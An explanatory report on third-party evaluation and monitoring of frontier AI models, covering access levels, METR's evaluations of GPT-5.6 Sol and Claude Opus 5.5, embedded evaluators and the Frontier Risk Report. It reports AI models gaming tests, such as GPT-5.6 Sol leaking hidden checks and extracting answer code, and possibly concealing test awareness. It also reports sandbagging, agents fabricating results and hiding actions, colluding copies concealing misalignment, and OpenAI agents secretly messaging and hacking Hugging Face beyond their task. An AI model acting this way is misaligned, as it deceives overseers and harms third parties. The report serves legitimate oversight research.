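# Third-party evaluation and monitoring of AI models as a basis for trust

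## What outside evaluation is and why it is asked for

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing of a model, or its developer's safety practices, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor one of its customers. Outsiders have tested some of the most capable models since 2023, mostly by agreement with the companies and on terms the companies largely set. The aim is to give people who cannot see inside an AI company some reason, beyond the company's word, to believe its safety claims.

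A hospital might want a language model to summarise patient records, or a bank might want one to screen loan applications. They can try the model out, but they cannot see what data the developer trained it on, which tests it failed before release, how well its safeguards hold against a determined attacker, or whether it has changed since they tried it. The developer knows most of this but is also selling the model. If a patient is harmed, a court may ask whether the hospital took reasonable care, and there is no settled standard yet for what reasonable care means here.

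Adverse selection in the market makes the hospital's position worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a careful developer pays for its safety work, while a careless one can make the same claims after spending less, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The paper proposes that competent outsiders do the checking once, on everyone's behalf, so that each hospital need not attempt it alone. Several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out such checks, so they have a stake in the proposal, but their account of the buyer's problem is sound.

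### Evaluation, verification, audit and monitoring

People in the field use "verification" and "evaluation" loosely, but the difference matters when a company announces that an outsider has "checked" its model. Brundage and colleagues use verification to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation more broadly covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Testers who count how often a model gets a drug dose wrong are evaluating it, even if the developer made no claim about doses.

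Most evaluations involve giving a model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some test for capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. A few assess the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and add that its auditors must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing a model only through the interface available to any customer is therefore not an audit. By this definition,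 they judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when most evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users.

Monitoring is repeated or continuous checking. Its main use for an auditor is to catch changes that would make an earlier conclusion false.

Who does the checking also matters. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, describes how industry generally uses these terms. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, even if it hires consultants to help. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as when a bank sends its own engineers to inspect an AI vendor. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body with no direct relationship to the customer or the supplier.

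AI researchers sometimes define "third-party" more narrowly. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" for evaluators under contract to the developer and "third-party" for those who are independent of it. By that definition, much of the best-known testing of unreleased models is second-party work, because the evaluator needs the developer's agreement to see the model. OpenAI and most journalists call the same kind of work third-party. This broader label is convenient, but it doesn't indicate how independent the evaluator was. The *FLARE-AI* distinction is useful because independent evaluators far outnumber contracted ones, cover more ground and can respond quickly when a problem appears. However, they usually have access only to the public product.

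### Before release, during internal use, after deployment

In the familiar kind of outside evaluation, the developer hands over a nearly finished model before release, and the evaluator tries to find out whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The obvious danger is that the evaluator misses a harmful capability, which is more likely when the work is rushed. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard among evaluators gives 20 business days or more as the time often needed.

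More time would not fix every weakness of such tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the problem of "evaluation awareness", where a model can tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. A model that can also deceive could look harmless to the evaluator and behave differently once customers have it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific test settings. He also thought some findings were meaningful, and cited strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue goals far beyond them.

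A developer's staff may use a model to write code and run experiments long before its release, and some models are never released. A model can therefore cause harm without any customer using it. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint, the saved version that a company intends to ship, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo was arguing for evaluators who work inside the developer, and it has since become one at OpenAI. Its point about timing holds regardless of who makes it, because a test cannot prevent damage that has already happened.

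Outside evaluation at this stage has a precedent. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the non-profit METR, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside AI developers might act against those developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. The assessment covered a single month ending in mid-March, so it could offer little assurance about the models the same companies were training by July.

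UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the kinds of change after deployment that call for testing a model again. A developer may update the model, connect it to web search or other software, fine-tune it for a specific field (train it further on specialised material), or let it take in longer documents. Outside research may also show users how to get more out of an unchanged model.

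Customers cannot see some changes to a model. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker versions during heavy load without telling anyone, which would matter a good deal to the bank with its loan applications. They warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. Yet the outside assessments they reviewed were one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them.

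### Why the developer's own account is not enough

There is a real case for company self-reports. Developers know their models best, and some claim that this makes them better testers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that staff who know a model well can, for example, word a prompt to draw out its best performance, where a stranger might record a failure and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill. Developers can also test throughout training, which an evaluator who arrives for the last week cannot do. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, notes that testing throughout training lets developers find weaknesses and change their safety measures before deployment.

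A company that evaluates its own model has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if it decides the model is not safe enough. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even without pressure, members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts.

Their most telling comparison is with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. These employees had expertise and access but lacked the freedom to use them. The analogy is imperfect,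 since most failures of AI models kill nobody. But AI companies face weaker oversight in one respect, because Boeing answered to a regulator with legal powers over its aircraft, while NPR found in autumn 2026 that no law required a third-party evaluation of an AI model.

There is also some direct evidence that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes tested models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. These are a handful of cases, reported by people who favour outside testing. They show that in-house testing leaves gaps, but not how many remain after outside testing.

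Developers cannot replace outside evaluation by publishing everything, partly because some details would do harm in public. Developers already withhold their analyses of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a full description of a safeguard could also help people get around it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as Anthropic's reason for not publishing all of its safety information. It also gives a commercial reason, with computing and training information as examples.

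The commercial reason deserves more suspicion. Competitors could certainly copy a training method, but a developer that alone decides what counts as a trade secret can also use that label to hide bad news. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings who says that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this overlap has led to disputes.

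Even with complete disclosure, the hospital would not be able to interpret the test logs. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model is poor at hacking, or that the testers gave it the wrong tools and too little time. Telling these apart takes someone who has run many such tests. Shareholders have a similar problem with a company's books, so they rely on auditors who read the confidential records and publish an opinion. Outside evaluation of AI follows the same arrangement. The hospital then has to trust the evaluator as well as the developer, so it needs to know who the evaluators are.

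### Who does the evaluating

Non-profits have done much of the best-known outside evaluation. METR concentrates on what models can do on their own and whether those models might act against their developers, while SecureBio concentrates on biology. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, an AI research non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

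Apollo Research used to belong to the same group. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because it expected to struggle to meet growing demand as a non-profit. It has taken money from investors and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents.

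Other evaluators were commercial from the start. Vals AI scores models on the tasks of professionals such as lawyers and financial analysts, which is close to what the bank wants to know. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues doubt that such bodies can do most of the evaluation, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. They also doubt that private evaluators can do without public supervision. They therefore propose that private bodies do the auditing while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligence.

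Few people can evaluate AI models independently, and developers have a large say in who they are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews the research and finds that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, while researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Evaluators are concentrated in well-resourced places, and people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented, so a hospital in Nairobi may find that nobody has tested a model on data resembling its patients.

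### The early arrangements, 2023 to 2024

The practice began informally. In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. It had early access to several versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them and never saw the version OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the abilities being tested.

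METR later said that it had not audited either model, although many observers thought it had. It did not claim to provide meaningful oversight, and regarded the work as research collaboration or an informal pilot of what an audit might involve. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release.

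Governments made outside evaluation more regular in 2024. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. In August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to major new models before and after public release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. The agreements were voluntary memoranda of understanding.

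Demand for something stronger rose in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face incident came to light. According to ITPro, the incident led to many similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, and Anthropic said it would set up its own programme, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By the end of the month, six companies had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

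## How outsiders test a model before release

The pledges of autumn 2026 promise some outside evaluators almost as much access as an employee has. Pre-release evaluations are usually more limited. An evaluator sends prompts to an unreleased model over the internet for a few days or weeks, interprets the responses, and writes a summary that the developer reads before the public does. The stages are much the same each time, and a mistake at any of them can make the result misleading. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a useful example because the main measurement failed and METR explained why in its summary (METR, 2026).

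### Agreeing the question

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations, twelve of which came from partnerships with the developer. METR did the other three, on the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement, as it occasionally does with models that are already public.

The company and the outside evaluator first agree on what kind of work the evaluator will do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. In an independent evaluation, outsiders use their own methods to answer a question such as whether the model could help with a cyberattack. In a methodology review, they check the company's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download.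 It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, and few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment to test this. In the third arrangement, OpenAI asks specialists, such as biologists, to try their own scenarios on a model and score how useful its guidance is.

The main danger at this stage is that readers will treat a test of one property as evidence about another. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and gave less attention to its alignment, because it judged that limited capability does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control in current models. That choice is defensible, but a hospital cannot infer from "METR evaluated this model" how often the model gets drug doses wrong.

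### Receiving the model

The developer usually provides the model through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Evaluators often start on an early checkpoint because the final one doesn't exist yet. If training continues, they may describe a model that no customer will ever use. A longer test can increase this risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day test.

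Safeguards can make it hard to tell what a model is capable of. If a model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters a lot if someone later finds a way around the safeguards. Developers can therefore give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which also answers harmful requests. OpenAI says organisations that test for cyber and biological risks have used its models both with and without safety measures.

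OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. METR could read the raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*.

### How much access is enough?

Evaluators and companies had no common way of describing such lists, so Charnock and colleagues proposed one. They treat access to the model, information about it, and time separately, because a company can give evaluators plenty of one but little of another.

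With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Access to raw chains of thought and helpful-only versions still counts as black-box in this scheme. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access covers the rest of the model's workings, so the evaluator can read and alter its activations (the internal values it computes while processing text) and its gradients, which indicate how changing its weights would affect its output.

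Deeper access helps because sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator with black-box access may never see it. An evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities has a better chance of estimating how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. With white-box access, they can also search the model's activations for signs of lying, or alter them to provoke behaviour that no prompt would produce.

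Information about a model affects what evaluators look for and what they can conclude from the results. The kinds of information Charnock and colleagues cover are training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the developer's internal tests, and its safety measures. An evaluator who knows that the training data contained a lot of virology can write harder virology questions. One who reads the full internal test reports could discover that a company had published only the results it got with its safeguards switched on. Sometimes a company offers much less, such as a yes or no answer. OpenAI once formally confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This was useful to know, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

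Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses, but they have little time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

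The paper combines these elements into three access levels. Companies that sign the Code agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't explain what that means in practice, but it names three standards that would qualify, and Charnock and colleagues match each one to a level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the level supports | Matching standard in the EU Code |
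|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Basic assurance and a search for vulnerabilities; may suit minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods and error margins of the developer's own tests | Better-targeted tests and firmer estimates of what the model can do; may suit significant jumps in capability | "the state of the art" |
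| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk; may suit step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" processes |

If an evaluator at AL1 gets a model to break into a test server, that shows the model can do it. A failed attempt at AL1 is much weaker evidence that the model can't. Failure is stronger evidence at AL2, where the evaluator has also tried to bring out the ability by training the model, and stronger still at AL3, but at no level does it prove that the model lacks the ability.

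The match with the EU Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The match is also awkward because "best practice" sounds like the highest standard, but here it corresponds to the shallowest of the three levels of access.

Companies have reasons to hesitate about AL3. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. Someone who works with several developers might also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They concede that these measures take up staff time, and that some of the technical tools for private access are still too inefficient to use at scale.

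Under their scheme, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw more than any customer would, but its published list of the access it had includes neither fine-tuning nor a view of the model's internals.

### Choosing the tasks

An evaluator needs tasks that bear on the question and that the model might plausibly fail. Tasks that models might fail have become difficult to find. If a model passes nearly every task, the test is "saturated" and shows only that the model's ability is above what the test can measure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy when the company assessed whether the model could automate research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff. The opinions of 16 employees are useful, but they are a weak substitute for a test. In *AI R&D-relevant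 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Hard tasks take a long time to build, so an evaluator with a week or two of access has to use existing ones. Public tests are convenient, but a model may have seen the answers in training. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Time Horizon 1.1, its own collection of software tasks.

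### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance, so that a failure doesn't simply reflect a bad set-up. The evaluator tries different instructions, gives the model suitable tools and enough computing time and, if the developer permits, trains it further. The evaluator also chooses a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple harness based on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking actions.

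Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, and the testers may not notice. Anthropic did notice in one case discussed in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the company's own safety tests. The test checked whether the model could time harmful actions well enough to get away with them. Anthropic had elicited the ability so weakly that it lost confidence in the result, and it had no other test to use instead. The commentary recommends assuming that future models have this ability, which seems prudent because a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have good reason to fail the test on purpose.

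Practical problems can also undermine an evaluation. A model's responses vary between attempts, so an evaluator needs to run each task many times to get a meaningful average. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how many requests an evaluator can send may leave too few attempts for a statistically sound result. Software can also crash, and an evaluator short of time may be unable to rerun the failed attempts.

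### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote and did during an attempt, and evaluators read it to find out what a score means. A failed attempt might be a refusal, the result of a broken tool, or "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. OpenAI says that access to the chain of thought allowed outside assessors to identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that might not have been visible otherwise.

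There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators take samples or have another model read them. Anthropic, for example, drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and had a model check them for sandbagging and refusals. thezvi objects that this works only if a model that hides its abilities also admits it in its visible reasoning. Anthropic answers that a model would be unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it. This argument is reasonable for current models, but it weakens as models get better at controlling what they write.

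Transcripts can also show that a model succeeded by cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Some tasks use hidden checks to decide whether the model's program works, and GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about those checks. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

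### Scoring: why GPT-5.6 Sol got three different results

METR summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that would take a person two hours, but it can't necessarily run for two hours itself.

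METR estimates a model's time horizon by comparing its success rate on each task with the time a skilled person needs. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks.

METR therefore had to decide what to do with the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, and the decision changed everything.

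| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't completed the task as set, so it seems fair to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to complete the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with software skills it never demonstrated, although finding a way to cheat takes some skill too. This method also pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

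Throwing out the doubtful attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. An estimate that could mean either a couple of days' work or five years' is of no use in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgements partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and partly on the assumption that AI capabilities had continued to follow their long-term trend. The judgements may well be right, but an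 outside test is supposed to check the developer's numbers and that assumption, not rely on them.

### The developer's review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary before publication. Such restrictions are normal for OpenAI, whose published contract excerpts treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require written approval before an evaluator publishes anything based on them. The excerpts allow evaluators to publish non-commercial research on the released version without that approval.

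METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report for confidential information and leave its safety conclusions alone. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same caution applies whenever a developer can block a report, because outsiders see only the reports it approved and can't tell whether there were others.

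### The Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation

In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR took no payment and had API access for 10 business days, half the time the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. It appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model.

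The questions were narrower than for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. One was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

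These tasks suit the question about future research fairly well, because a model that is good at speeding up the training of small models may be able to help with large ones. The question about the past concerns the company, so an evaluator cannot find out how fast Anthropic's researchers worked over the summer by prompting the model, and needs information that only the company has.

METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its safety policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". This is a much weaker claim than saying that outsiders confirmed the company's finding, because a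 short test that finds nothing surprising is consistent with many other conclusions too.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research described, can distort the result even if every other stage goes well. A test environment often contains clues that it is a test, such as a company with no history or an overly convenient temptation, and a capable model may detect them.

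A model's recognising that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. If a model breaks into a test server, it has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. The model might have done so because it was honest or because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

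Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This method detects only the suspicions that the model writes down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo, which had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model stated it was being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The lower count could mean that the newer model is worse at recognising tests, or that it recognises them just as well but no longer says so, and counting statements can't show which. The second possibility would be worse for evaluators than a model that states its suspicions. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower count as good news.

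METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected cases of cheating and concealment during internal use and told METR about them. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably also catch something more serious, such as a model that systematically sought power. It also credited OpenAI for not training the model on its chain of thought, since a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions.

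METR acknowledges that if the next model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade detection. Some incidents OpenAI reported already point towards evasion, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. According to METR, a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

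### Later versions, new tools and internal use

Even with plenty of time, good tasks and an honest model, an evaluation describes only one version of the model in one setup. Because developers update their models often, evaluators sometimes extend an old conclusion to a new version. In November 2025, METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously found that incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks through automated research or models that copy themselves and escape control. It judged the new model an incremental improvement and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

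This is a sensible way to save effort if the change really is small. METR's judgement depended on there being no important changes to what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. An outsider can't observe most of these by chatting with the model and has to learn about them from the developer.

New tools can affect a model's performance as much as new training. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software around a model can significantly affect how it performs even when the model stays the same.

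Before Apollo objected that pre-release tests come too late for harm during internal use, a January 2025 post listed on METR's *Updates* page, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. METR's later work at Anthropic gives an idea of what such tests leave out. METR's staff had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees and saw results from unreleased models.

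METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. This doesn't directly contradict the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, because the part due to AI could still fall short of a doubling and both of METR's estimates are very uncertain. However, the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

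## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR could count Anthropic's unreleased models in its October estimate because its staff were working inside the company. People in the field call this embedded evaluation. An outside organisation sends staff to work inside a developer, where they use internal systems or question employees but still answer to the organisation that sent them. In an early example, which METR lists under March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. By December, evaluators had begun larger projects inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the main dispute was over what they could see and publish.

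### What evaluators can learn inside

A finished model reveals little about its training. If a model behaves honestly in every test, the developer may have made it honest, or may have trained it on so many similar tests that it learned to pass them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. An evaluator inside the company can compare versions of the model saved at different points in training and check what the developer was rewarding when the behaviour changed.

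Outsiders also know little about how a company uses its own models. Besides its staff survey, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but the public had seen at most a summary.

When an AI agent misbehaves on a company's own servers, the records usually stay within the company. Four developers gave METR access to some of these records for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

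Employees know things that nobody has written down, and they can raise problems that an evaluator would not have known to request documents about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received interviews with key staff as well as internal documents and written answers to its questions.

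Inside access also lets evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety rules. For example, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

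Another METR review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on much less information. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they still relied on Anthropic's own account of its evidence.

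### The Frontier Risk Report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, was an early attempt to study four AI companies from the inside at once. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

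METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' defences. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

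The companies had less control over this report than over METR's earlier work. METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the joint report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

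METR made large concessions to get this far, including letting any company leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without the public learning why, or even that it had taken part. It is mildly reassuring that none of the four named companies did so, but METR knew throughout that any of them could, which gave it a reason to avoid upsetting them.

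The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note.

METR says with unusual frankness that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as most careful writers would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This matters more, because a hospital choosing between two developers, for example, needs that comparison.

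METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. Part of the difficulty is that METR has less bargaining power than the companies. If a company ends the arrangement, it loses some credibility, but METR loses access to what it is trying to study.

### The Hugging Face investigation

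The most detailed outside account of an AI incident so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the intended method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work.

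OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers properly, though OpenAI had set up no such check.

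Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning, so independent investigators needed access to those records to explain why the agents acted as they did. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

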